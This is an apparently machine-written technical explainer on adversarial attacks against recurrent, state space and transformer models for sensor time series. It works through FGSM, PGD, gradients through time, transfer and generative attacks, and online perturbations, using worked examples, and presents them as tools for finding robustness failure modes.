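# Using adversarial inputs to find failure modes in recurrent and sequence models

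## Sequence models and adversarial inputs

A sequence model takes an ordered series of inputs, such as sensor readings or words, and produces one output or a series of outputs. Wristbands use such models to infer from motion whether the wearer is walking or sitting, and laboratories use them to infer the state of a machine from its instruments. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model err. The idea comes from security. The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists attacks on spam filters from 2004 among the early cases. According to the taxonomy, two groups independently discovered in 2013 that a network's gradients can be used to find small changes to an input that reverse the network's decision. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues,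 2016) extended the method to models that read their input step by step. Engineers can use the same method to find where their own models fail before anyone depends on them.

### From measurement to action

*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) describes the usual steps by which a phone worn at the waist recognises what a person is doing. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, 50 times a second, and a filter removes noise. The software then cuts the stream into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, and passes each window to a classifier, either as raw numbers or as summary statistics. The classifier scores six activities: standing, sitting, lying down, walking, walking upstairs and walking downstairs. The activity with the highest score becomes the label, and a program or a person acts on it. For instance, a rehabilitation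 service might tell a physiotherapist that a patient has not walked all day.

Engineers call the window "sliding" because each one starts before the last has ended. With an overlap of one half, a new window begins every 1.28 seconds and each reading falls into two windows. Other systems advance the window in smaller steps. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, study a classifier at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, that helps operators align a bent crystal, which steers stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. Two monitors record beam losses while the crystal rotates, and the window advances one reading at a time. A disturbed reading therefore appears in as many successive windows as there are readings in a window, which can be 630. The operators look at the curve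 of the classifier's scores over the whole rotation and seldom at any one label, so an isolated error does little harm, but a run of errors can mislead them.

### How the models keep the past

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the reading at step t and h(t) is a vector that holds what the network has retained so far. In the simplest version, which Papernot and colleagues use to explain their attack, the network multiplies the current reading by one set of weights and the previous state by another, adds a constant, and passes the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are the same at every step, so the network can read sequences of any length. By the end of a window, 384 numbers (128 readings on three axes) have passed through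 one vector of fixed size, and the classifier cannot recover any information that vector has lost.

Simple recurrent networks lose early information quickly, and two widely used designs add gates to slow the loss. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. The network multiplies another quantity by these numbers, so a value of 0 blocks it and a value of 1 lets it through. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory, called the cell state, alongside the hidden state. *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) describes the LSTM's three gates: the forget gate controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate controls how much new content is added, and the output gate controls how much of the updated cell state passes into the hidden state.

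The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has one state and two gates. Its update gate mixes the old state with new content, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares to a valve mixing hot and cold water. Its reset gate controls how much of the old state is used to compute the new content. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014), when the reset gate is close to 0, the unit behaves as if it were reading the first item of a sequence. In both designs the gates depend on the current input, so a disturbed input can add false content and also change how much true content survives, or even overwrite it.

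A state space model (SSM) also compresses the past into a state, but its update is linear in that state:

H(t) = a(t) · H(t−1) + new content

In older models of this family, the factor a(t) is constant. In Mamba, the best-known recent one, it is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains, so the model can retain some parts of a signal and let others fade. The factor works much like a forget gate, except that the model computes it from the input alone, without using the state. *Mamba* (2023) reported that the model matched or outperformed strong transformers of the time, with computation that grows linearly with sequence length.

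A transformer keeps earlier inputs available instead of fitting them into a single running state. At each position, it computes weights that determine how much each input counts, a mechanism known as attention. The standard design compares every position with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. The most important difference for an attack is that a recurrent model or an SSM blends a false reading into its state, leaving later steps only the blend, while a transformer keeps the reading as one item among many, which later positions may weigh heavily or hardly at all. This does not guarantee safety, since the attention weights also depend on the inputs and an attack can shift them.

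All of these designs are in use on motion data. Chandankar and Burchard (2025), in *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation*, recognise activities with four transformers, one for each sensor location on the body, and average their scores over one-second windows. *MMA* (2025) presents a variant of Mamba for motion sensors and reports that it beats transformers and plain Mamba on several benchmarks, though the variant's developers made that comparison themselves. A testing method that worked on only one architecture would be of limited use, but the attacks below require only that a model's output change smoothly with its input.

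### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for a window, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the change that the attack adds. There are two standard ways to pose the problem. One looks for the smallest change that alters the output:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The other fixes a perturbation budget ε and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

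L is the loss, which training minimizes and which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The smallest-change version measures the distance from each window to its nearest error. The largest-loss version, run over a test set, measures the share of windows whose label does not change under a given budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) present both as measures of robustness in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and note that an exact solution is usually infeasible, so any practical attack only approximates the worst case. When the model outputs a series instead of a label, Papernot and colleagues look for the smallest change that brings the output within a set tolerance of a series the attacker has chosen.

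The bars around δ stand for a norm, a measure of size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose that the accelerometer's readings run from −1 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows an attack to change all 384 numbers in the window by 0.1 each, which gives an L2 norm of 0.1 × √384, or about 1.96. An attack with an L2 budget of 1.96 could make that same change, or it could change a single reading by 1.96, almost the full range, which the L-infinity budget would rule out.

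The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the largest-loss problem approximately, in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the window, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Close to x the loss is roughly linear in the input, so the best perturbation within an L-infinity budget changes each number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the 384 numbers mattered equally, these changes would raise the loss by 384 units, whereas random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 20. This is why, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh note, models misclassify adversarial inputs far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. For a recurrent network, backpropagation has to go through all the time steps to compute the gradient, but the formula stays the same.

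Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(zₖ), y)))

The iteration starts at x or at a random point near it, α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. For the L-infinity norm, Π clips every number to within ε of its original value. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) uses this clipped iteration as a baseline for attacks on time series, with α set between ε divided by the number of steps and ε. PGD usually finds errors that FGSM overshoots or misses, because the linear approximation of the loss becomes inaccurate over longer distances. PGD requires one gradient computation per step.

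Neither formula specifies where in the processing chain to apply the change, and a poor choice can make the test results badly misleading. The CERN software rescales each window to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and pads short windows with zeros. An attack on the rescaled numbers can produce a window that no signal could yield, because its mean is no longer 0 or its padding is no longer all zeros. When Fink and colleagues attacked the rescaled numbers without accounting for these constraints, the label seemed to hold on only 9.5% of the test windows. When they traced each altered window back to the raw signal and ran it through the real software, the figure rose to 76.7%. Most of the apparent failures came from inputs that the deployed system could never receive. An attack that starts from the raw signal avoids this error, although it may still produce a change that no physical disturbance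 would cause.

### What the attack knows and where it aims

A budget is one part of a threat model, which describes an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody could refute a claim of robustness without a threat model. If the adversary's goal is untargeted, the attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, such as sitting, standing or climbing stairs for the walking patient. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label. FGSM becomes targeted when y is the target label and the plus sign is changed to a minus, so that the step lowers the loss for that label.

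Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, either scores for every class or just the final label, and has to estimate which way to change the input from repeated queries. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. A transfer attack avoids most of the queries because the attacker builds a substitute model, uses full access to it to compute adversarial inputs, and then presents those inputs to the target.

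Sah and Ghasemzadeh measured how well adversarial inputs transfer between models of activity data. They computed the inputs on a small neural network and passed them to five classifiers of other kinds, including a decision tree and a support vector machine. On data from waist-worn phones, an iterated form of FGSM made the other classifiers err on 84% to 90% of inputs. When the attack had to produce the label "sitting", it succeeded on 25% to 42%. An attack that looks for the smallest change fooled the original network every time but the others in only 7% to 44% of cases, probably because it stops just past the original network's decision boundary and the other models' boundaries lie elsewhere. The results are old, and the perturbation limit was very large, at 0.5 on features scaled from −1 to 1, or a quarter of the full range. None of the models was recurrent, and all of them worked on summary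 statistics. The experiment shows that errors can transfer between models of activity, but testers can't apply its rates to a modern system under a realistic perturbation limit.

### Attackers, testers and failure modes

An attacker wants to cause harm or gain something through a wrong output, and one success may be enough. Attackers often don't need elaborate methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial cases among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

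Gradient methods are better suited to testers, who look for faults before a system is used. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a search for the worst case may find it directly. Testers also have access to the weights and no reason to ignore them. Robustness to a white-box attack implies robustness to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. However, finding a failure through a gradient search does not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

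An adversarial attack also finds individual failing inputs, each a single window on which the model errs, whereas a failure mode is a class of errors with a common cause or pattern. With a large enough budget, failing inputs are very easy to find. In Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiment, the iterated attack succeeded on 99.8% of the phone data against the network it was computed for. A list of almost every input doesn't help an engineer decide what to repair.

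Fink and colleagues come closer to failure modes because they begin from the operators' task and name two harmful outcomes in advance. The classifier may report alignment at a poor angle, making the operator stop the scan too early, or it may miss the true optimum, forcing another scan. In their main test, the classifier was right on 93.9% of unaltered windows, and its robust accuracy fell to 79.4% under attack, leaving several dozen failing inputs in a set of 296. They then tested whether errors persist, calling an error spurious if it disappears as soon as the window moves on by one reading. To look for longer runs of errors, they optimised one disturbance over sixteen neighbouring windows, requiring overlapping windows to share the same altered readings. The label flipped across the whole targeted stretch from "channeling", the sign of good alignment, to "partial well", a shallower effect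 that operators do not want.

They chose that single scan themselves and judged the result by eye. It shows an error that lasts long enough to mislead an operator, but a failure mode would have to recur on other scans for the same reason. After an attack on the activity classifier, the tester likewise has to check whether the errors share a cause. Suppose that 40 walking windows flip to "standing". If 35 of them come from people who walk slowly, and the damaging change always falls when the heel meets the ground, the tester probably has one fault to investigate instead of 40. The tester can then record more slow walkers to see whether the fault appears without an attack.

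## Computing an attack by gradients through time

FGSM and PGD both require the gradient of the loss with respect to every reading in the window. In a network without memory, the chain rule gives this gradient as a product of one derivative per layer. But a recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, and the chain rule cannot be applied directly to this loop. Earlier work on adversarial inputs had left this case open. Papernot and colleagues solved it with unfolding, a technique already used to train recurrent networks.

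### Unfolding the network

Unfolding writes the network as a chain of copies, one for each time step. For a window of three readings, the last state is

h(3) = f(f(f(h(0), x(1)), x(2)), x(3))

Unrolling the recurrent network over time removes its loop, and each reading enters at its own time step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the unrolled network as a deep network with one layer per time step. Training backpropagates through these layers to find how the loss depends on the weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the same computation to find how the loss depends on the readings. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for all 384 numbers in an accelerometer window, using roughly as much computation as one training step on that window.

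Take the simple recurrent network, with weights W on the previous state, weights U on the reading and a constant b:

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

A small change in the reading x(k) first alters the state h(k), which alters h(k+1), and so on up to the last state h(T). The chain rule multiplies these effects:

∂h(T)/∂x(k) = J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(k+1) · ∂h(k)/∂x(k)

J(t) = ∂h(t)/∂h(t−1) = D(t) W

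J(t) is a Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of each number in the new state with respect to each number in the old one. D(t) is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh at step t. Each slope equals 1 − h(t)² and lies between 0 and 1. The product contains T − k Jacobians, one for each step between the reading and the end of the window. Multiplying the product by the derivative of the loss with respect to h(T) gives the gradient that FGSM uses.

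*Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the same Jacobians describe how a disturbance to the state propagates forward through the network. The gradient therefore measures how much of a small sensor error remains when the model gives its answer. Later readings also affect the Jacobians, so nobody can compute the gradient exactly while the signal is still arriving.

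### An example with three readings

The smallest case has a single number as its state, a recurrent weight of 0.9 and an input weight of 1:

h(t) = tanh(0.9 h(t−1) + x(t)), with h(0) = 0

Let the readings be 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, and let the model answer "positive" if h(3) is above 0. The states come out as 0.291, 0.161 and 0.045, so the answer is "positive" by a small margin. The slopes of tanh at the three steps are 0.915, 0.974 and 0.998. Working backwards from the last reading, the gradients are

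∂h(3)/∂x(3) = 0.998

∂h(3)/∂x(2) = 0.998 × 0.9 × 0.974 = 0.875

∂h(3)/∂x(1) = 0.875 × 0.9 × 0.915 = 0.721

Each step back in time multiplies the gradient by another factor of 0.9 and another slope, so the oldest reading has the least influence. All three gradients are positive, so FGSM lowers the final state by subtracting ε from every reading. With ε = 0.05, the gradients predict a final state of 0.045 − 0.05 × (0.721 + 0.875 + 0.998), or about −0.085. Running the altered readings through the network gives −0.087.

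| Change | Readings | h(3) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.045 | positive |
| All lowered by 0.05 | 0.25, −0.15, −0.15 | −0.087 | negative |
| Only the first lowered | 0.25, −0.10, −0.10 | 0.008 | positive |
| Only the second lowered | 0.30, −0.15, −0.10 | 0.0005 | positive |
| Only the last lowered | 0.30, −0.10, −0.15 | −0.005 | negative |

Changing a single reading by 0.05 flips the answer only if it is the last reading, and then only barely. Changing all three readings by slightly more than 0.017 each is also enough to flip it.

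If a knock to the sensor changes the first reading to 3, the states become 0.995, 0.662 and 0.458, and the gradient for the first reading falls from 0.721 to about 0.0035. The gradient falls because tanh is almost flat so far from zero, with a slope of only 0.01 at this step. Engineers call such a unit saturated. Lowering the first reading by 0.05 now changes the final state by about 0.0002.

The first reading still has a large effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 3 lifted the final state from 0.045 to 0.458, and lowering it from 3 to about 0.24, with the other readings unchanged, flips the answer. That is a drop of 2.76, but extrapolating from the gradient would predict that a drop of about 129 is needed. A small gradient shows only that small changes have little effect, so a tester who ranked the readings by their gradients would dismiss the one that does most to keep the answer positive.

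### How influence fades or grows

With a recurrent weight of 0.9, no factor in the product can exceed 0.9. In a window of 128 readings, 127 steps separate the first state from the last, so the product is at most 0.9 to the power of 127, which is less than two millionths. The first reading has practically no influence on the answer, so an attack on it would achieve nothing.

When the state is a vector, the same argument applies to the norm of W, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if the norm is below 1, the product shrinks exponentially with distance in time. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so a norm below 4 is enough. Pascanu and colleagues state this condition using the largest eigenvalue of W, but their proof bounds the norm, which can be larger. If the norm is above the limit, the product can grow, but it may not, because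 the slopes may still keep the factors below 1.

A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input, h(t) = tanh(2 h(t−1)), shows how small differences can grow. Started at 0.001, its state roughly doubles at each step at first and reaches 0.95 after a dozen steps. Started at −0.001, it reaches −0.95. The state settles near one of two resting values, about 0.96 and −0.96, depending on the sign of its starting value. Once it has settled, each step multiplies a small disturbance by 2 × (1 − 0.96²), or about 0.16, so the disturbance shrinks to almost nothing within a few steps. Pascanu and colleagues explain more generally that gradients can explode when a small change moves the state across the boundary between regions that lead to different resting values. These boundaries matter to a tester because a brief early error near one can have a lasting effect.

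Gates let influence reach further back. Along an LSTM's cell state, the factor at each step is the value of the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 28% of a change in the cell state remains after 127 steps. An SSM behaves the same way, with a(t) as the factor. Gradients can still grow in gated models. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) had to cap exploding gradients while training an LSTM on longer windows.

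Faded gradients affect an attack differently depending on its budget. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it changes an early reading by the full ε even if this has almost no effect. An attack with an L2 budget puts most of its change where the gradient is largest, which is in the last readings of the window if the model's memory fades. If all the failing inputs from such an attack have disturbances near the end, the cause may be the model's short memory rather than anything peculiar to the final movements.

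### The first attacks on recurrent networks

FGSM requires continuous inputs. Papernot and colleagues also wanted to attack models that read words, and their own attack uses the derivatives of the outputs instead of the loss. Unfolding yields a table of sensitivities

S(i, j) = ∂y(j)/∂x(i)

with one entry for every pair of input step i and output step j. To change a chosen output, the attack alters the input steps with large entries for that output.

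The attack was first tested on an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each word as a point with 128 coordinates, and its dictionary contains about 10,000 words. A small step in the direction of the gradient almost always leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word, so the attack searches the dictionary instead. It takes a word from the review, uses the Jacobian to determine whether each coordinate should rise or fall, and substitutes the dictionary word whose displacement from the original best matches these directions. It repeats this elsewhere in the review until the classification flips. In one negative review, replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent" was enough.

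The attack succeeded on all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06, or about one in eight. However, the network had been trained on these reviews. It classified all of them correctly before the attack but only 78.21% of about 500 new ones, so it had largely memorised its training data, and its weakness may be poor evidence about a model that generalises better. The experiment was also an easy test of gradients through time. The network averaged its outputs over all the words before classifying the review, so every word had a short path to the result, and the effect of an early word did not have to persist through 70 steps of the state.

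Three Stanford students, Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon, later tried the attack on test-set reviews in *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*. They cut the reviews at 250 words and used an LSTM that classifies from its state after the last word. They allowed at most 35 changes and made them among the most recent words, reasoning that an LSTM's memory is finite. The network's accuracy was 82.24% on the unaltered test set and 39.86% under attack, though they attacked only 291 reviews. A cruder method, which swapped the five most telling words in each review without using gradients, lowered accuracy to 59.36%.

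Anderson and colleagues had expected substitute words such as "horrible" but found "brute" and "sonogram", which led them to ask what the model had learned. A word that changes the model's classification of many different reviews would be a first sign of a failure mode. However, the altered texts were often gibberish, and a model's output on gibberish doesn't show how it treats reviews that people write.

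In their second experiment, Papernot and colleagues used a simple recurrent network that outputs a series of numbers. The data were 100 synthetic pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five values per input step and three per output step. They made some outputs depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. The attack had to change one output value at step 5 and another at step 8 while leaving the rest nearly unchanged, so it searched for inputs to which the outputs at these steps were strongly sensitive and the outputs at all other steps only weakly sensitive. It made its main changes at input steps 4 and 6, which are one and two steps before their targets, as expected from how the data were constructed.

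The evidence is a single plotted example without a success rate, but it suggests the Jacobian has uses beyond attacks. Engineers usually know which past readings should affect an output, and they can check the sensitivities against that expectation. Suppose a model of machine temperature should respond to the heating power of the last minute. If it is most sensitive to a reading from an hour ago, the engineers have found a suspicious dependence before altering any input.

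### From words to sensor readings

Sensor values don't have to come from a dictionary. An acceleration of 0.31 is as valid as one of 0.30, so an attack can add the computed change directly, within the instrument's resolution and range. Researchers could therefore adopt FGSM and its iterated form from image recognition almost unchanged. The iterated form, called the basic iterative method (BIM) or iFGSM, is the clipped iteration described above as PGD, started from the original signal.

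*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) tested FGSM and BIM on the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. FGSM reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%, according to *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020), which reports the same experiment. Short series were harder to attack, and the dataset with the shortest series, 24 readings each, was the second hardest. This may be because each reading adds a small amount to the loss under FGSM, and a short series has fewer readings. The experiment showed that small changes can mislead time series classifiers, but its target was a ResNet, a convolutional network with no recurrent state. It therefore did not test the long products of Jacobians that an attack on a recurrent network depends on.

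Krishan and colleagues attacked LSTMs that forecast numbers. One predicted a household's daily electricity use from four years of records, with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its root-mean-square error, a typical size of the forecast error, was 0.076 on unaltered data. With ε = 0.05 the error rose to 0.117 under FGSM and 0.129 under BIM, and with ε = 0.25 it rose to 0.375 and 0.458. An error of almost half the full range makes the forecast useless, but the attack could also change each input by up to a quarter of that range. The model used only the previous day as input, which is a single step in daily data, so this attack on an LSTM involved no propagation through time either.

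Their second model, which is a better test, read five days of a hard disk's self-monitoring data and predicted how many days remained until failure. BIM raised its error from 0.07 to 0.36 at ε = 11, on values scaled from 0 to 255. Krishan and colleagues call the model inherently robust to smaller perturbations because ε values of 0.05 to 0.2 raised the error by less than 5%. The comparison with the electricity model is misleading because that model's values were scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.2 was a fifth of their range but less than a thousandth of the disk data's range. Relative to the range, the disk model was more fragile. A change of about 4% quintupled its error, while a change of 5% raised the electricity model's error by roughly two thirds.

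Gradient attacks have also failed on recurrent models. In *Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM on 30,000 samples from a driving simulator to tell whether a car turns left, turns right or goes straight. With a perturbation budget of 0.006 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, neither FGSM nor PGD found any errors. At 0.03, each succeeded on 0.33% of the samples. At 0.06, FGSM succeeded on 21.66% and PGD on 3.8%.

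With suitable settings, PGD should rarely do worse than FGSM, but here it found less than a fifth as many errors, which suggests too few steps or a poor step size. Ma and colleagues also searched with a simplified automaton they had extracted from the network, and this method succeeded on 20.52% to 53.72% of the samples. They give different unit sizes for different methods, so the budgets are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that the low success rates of FGSM and PGD are weak evidence of robustness.

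Computing the attack on a substitute model avoids the need for the recurrent network's gradients. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, did this for models that recognise characters from the path of a pen. On handwritten digits, BIM with a budget of 0.1 on coordinates from −1 to 1 cut the accuracy of the substitute, a convolutional network, from 98.9% to 10.9%. On the same altered digits, an LSTM that reads the path in both directions still reached 93.9% accuracy and a transformer 91.3%. An attack that looks for the smallest change cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 0.69% but left the LSTM's at 98.2%. Sah and Ghasemzadeh also found that such attacks transferred poorly on activity data.

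Tamura and colleagues then changed the timing of the points instead of adding noise to them. Their method repeatedly deletes a point where the path matters most to the convolutional network's answer and inserts one where it matters least, at the midpoint between two neighbours. The drawn digit looks nearly the same, but the LSTM's accuracy fell to 70.2% and the transformer's to 68.8%. A search confined to changes in the values would have missed these errors. They used the LSTM only as a target for transferred inputs, so they did not measure how well it withstands attacks computed from its own gradients.

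### Attacks that a second network generates

Iterated attacks are slow. By the rule that Krishan and colleagues used to set the number of steps, BIM at the largest budget on the disk data took 1,104 steps, each with its own gradient computation. GENADA, the method of Baronov and colleagues, moves this cost to a training phase. A second network, the generator G, receives a window and outputs a perturbation:

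δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh keeps every change within the budget. During training, the target's weights stay fixed while the generator's weights change to push the target towards the wrong one of two classes. The trained generator then needs one forward pass per window and no gradients. For the attack itself, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every reading changes by the full ε. An iterated version, iGENADA, applies the generator several times in smaller steps.

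They tested the method on three UCR datasets with series of 144 to 235 readings and two classes each. The budget was large, at 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. The fooling rate is the share of test series whose label changes under attack, including those that change from wrong to right. For the LSTM and the transformer among the targets, the rates were as follows:

| Attack | PowerCons, LSTM | GunPoint, LSTM | Strawberry, LSTM | PowerCons, transformer | GunPoint, transformer | Strawberry, transformer |
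|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.1% | 53.3% | 82.4% | 38.2% | 87.6% | 62.9% |
| iFGSM | 11.3% | 82.0% | 87.3% | 67.4% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| GENADA | 18.5% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 66.1% | 77.3% | 95.1% |
| iGENADA | 67.4% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 57.2% | 90.7% | 90.0% |

Adding a convolutional network as a third target made nine combinations of dataset and model. The ordinary iterated attack had the highest rate in six, and a generative attack had the highest rate in three. The comparison also favors the generative attacks, because each of their rates is the best result among several generator designs. Testers with access to the gradients therefore have little reason to switch to a generative attack for its strength alone.

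The LSTM on PowerCons is the exception. iFGSM changed 11.3% of its labels, fewer than single-step FGSM did, while iGENADA changed 67.4%. A tester who relied on iFGSM, usually the stronger of the two standard attacks, would have missed most of the failing inputs. Baronov and colleagues do not explain the gap. PGD also did worse than a single-step attack against an LSTM on the driving data, and in both cases another kind of search found many more errors.

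Baronov and colleagues present the attack as suitable for a black-box setting, but training the basic generator requires the target's gradients throughout. A second variant reduces this need by computing iFGSM perturbations once for the whole training set, storing them, and training the generator to imitate them. They argue that a generator that imitated iFGSM perfectly could not outperform it. Generators built on S4, an SSM, nevertheless did so against two of the three targets on the Strawberry data, so an imperfect imitator can apparently find errors that iFGSM misses.

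The gain in speed is plausible, although Baronov and colleagues show it only in a plot and give no numerical timings. It matters most to a tester attacking a very large number of windows, for instance after every change to the data. The generator might also help find failure modes, because it has to learn one rule for producing harmful changes across many windows instead of solving each window separately. If it always disturbs the same phase of a movement, that phase is worth examining. The researchers did not examine their generators in this way, and each dataset had two classes, so only one wrong answer was possible.

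## Attacks on a signal as it arrives

FGSM, PGD and GENADA need a complete window because the gradient for an early reading depends on later ones. If the network is running on a phone, by the time an activity window closes it is too late to change any reading but the last. A tester can use these methods on recordings, but the resulting perturbation is fitted to movements that nobody could have predicted when it began. The disturbances caused by a loose strap or failing sensor don't depend on later movements. To test a model against disturbances of this kind, the tester needs an attack that chooses each change when the reading arrives.

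### Steering the hidden state

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, took such an attack from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. They treat the network as a dynamical system, whose hidden state moves under the influence of its inputs, and the perturbation as a small extra control input. For the analysis they replace the network's separate steps with continuous motion:

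dh/dt = (f(h, x) − h) / Δ

Here f is the network's update and Δ is a small constant. On a clean signal, the state follows a path h(t) into a region where the classifier assigns high confidence to the correct label. The attack has to steer an altered path h′(t), which starts from the same point, away from that region.

A function V(h) measures how far the state still is from the region. Deka and colleagues build it from the probability p(h) that the classifier gives to the correct class:

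V(h) = max(0, 0.9 − p(h))²

V is zero once that probability reaches 0.9. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since V would then rise on correctly classified signals.) On a clean signal V falls over time, and the attack is designed to make it rise.

At any moment, the rate at which V changes on the altered path has three parts. The first is the fall that V would undergo on the clean path. The second comes from the gap that has already opened between the paths, and it can raise or lower V. The third comes from the current perturbation, and only this part is open to choice. Within an L-infinity budget ε, the choice that raises V fastest is

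δ(t) = ε · sign( (∂f/∂x)ᵀ ∇V )

with both derivatives taken at the current altered state. The attack needs the weights, the hidden state and the newest reading, all of which a white-box tester has at that moment. It computes one single-step Jacobian per reading, so the work grows linearly with the length of the signal. Earlier perturbations influence later ones because they have already moved the state, much as a thermostat responds to a room that it has already heated.

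The rule resembles FGSM without the product of later Jacobians, which makes it greedy. In the three-reading example of the previous section, the greedy rule lowers each reading by 0.05, exactly as FGSM does, because a lower state now means a lower state later. The two methods differ when the recurrent weight is −0.9 instead of 0.9. With this weight, the unaltered readings give a final state of 0.209. The greedy rule still lowers every reading, which reduces the final state to 0.167. FGSM lowers the first and last readings but raises the middle one, which reduces the final state to 0.087, a drop almost three times as large.

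Deka and colleagues also computed a perturbation by optimal control, which uses the complete signal to plan the whole perturbation while penalising the perturbation's size. They compared it with the greedy perturbation on one randomly generated sine wave. Both flipped the label with more than 94% confidence and changed sign at about the same moments, but the greedy one pushed the state towards the wrong class sooner. One wave is not enough to show how much knowing the whole signal in advance helps in general, and the example with the negative weight suggests that the benefit depends on the network.

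### How far two paths can separate

The same analysis limits the damage. Leaving out a constant that depends on V, the bound is

‖h′(t) − h(t)‖ ≤ ε · U(t) · exp(S(t))

U(t) is the sensitivity of the state's motion to the input, added up from the start to time t, and S(t) is the same sum for its sensitivity to the state itself. Sensitivity to the input therefore enters linearly and sensitivity to the state exponentially.

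In a discrete-time example, suppose that each new perturbation adds at most 0.001 to the gap between the perturbed and unperturbed states, and that no step enlarges the existing gap. After 128 steps, the gap is at most 0.128. Doubling the sensitivity to the input doubles this limit to 0.256. If each step can instead enlarge the existing gap by 5%, the limit rises to about 10.3. Controlling the weights on the state can therefore improve robustness more than controlling the weights on the input, as Deka and colleagues conclude. However, the limit of 10.3 is uninformative for a tanh unit, because two of its states can never differ by more than 2.

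The bound is loose partly because it measures sensitivity by norms, which are never negative, so its exponent can only grow, even in a network whose memory fades. For a lower bound, Deka and colleagues use the matrix measure, which describes how fast a linear system can stretch or shrink a vector and can be positive or negative. Let A be the sensitivity of the state's motion to the state, averaged between the two paths. If the matrix measure of −A is negative at all times, the paths keep separating even after the perturbation stops. Their theorem states that, under this condition, every input signal has some perturbation that drives the paths steadily apart. The proof constructs one by pushing the state in the direction in which the paths already differ.

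When the state is a single number, the condition means that each step multiplies the gap by more than 1. The tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 meets the condition near zero but not at its resting values, where gaps shrink. No tanh network can meet it in every state, because the states lie between −1 and 1, and a gap that grew by some minimum proportion at every step would soon exceed that range. The theorem is best read as describing limited stretches of a signal, such as the steps before the state settles.

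A growing gap between states does not guarantee a wrong label, because two distant states may both belong to the correct class. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a network that does not meet it may still be easy to fool, and guaranteeing stability requires a separate proof.

### What the online rule found

The first test used sine waves of 100 readings. A GRU had to separate waves with a period between 5 and 6 from waves with any other period up to 100, and it was right about 97% of the time. Its hidden state had only two numbers, so Deka and colleagues could draw the hidden state's paths on a plane. In one example with ε = 0.15, the GRU classified a wave correctly with over 95% confidence before the attack and incorrectly with over 99% confidence after it. Attacks on 1,000 waves from each class succeeded more often, and with smaller changes, on the waves with periods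 between 5 and 6, probably because this class is a narrow band with the other class on both sides.

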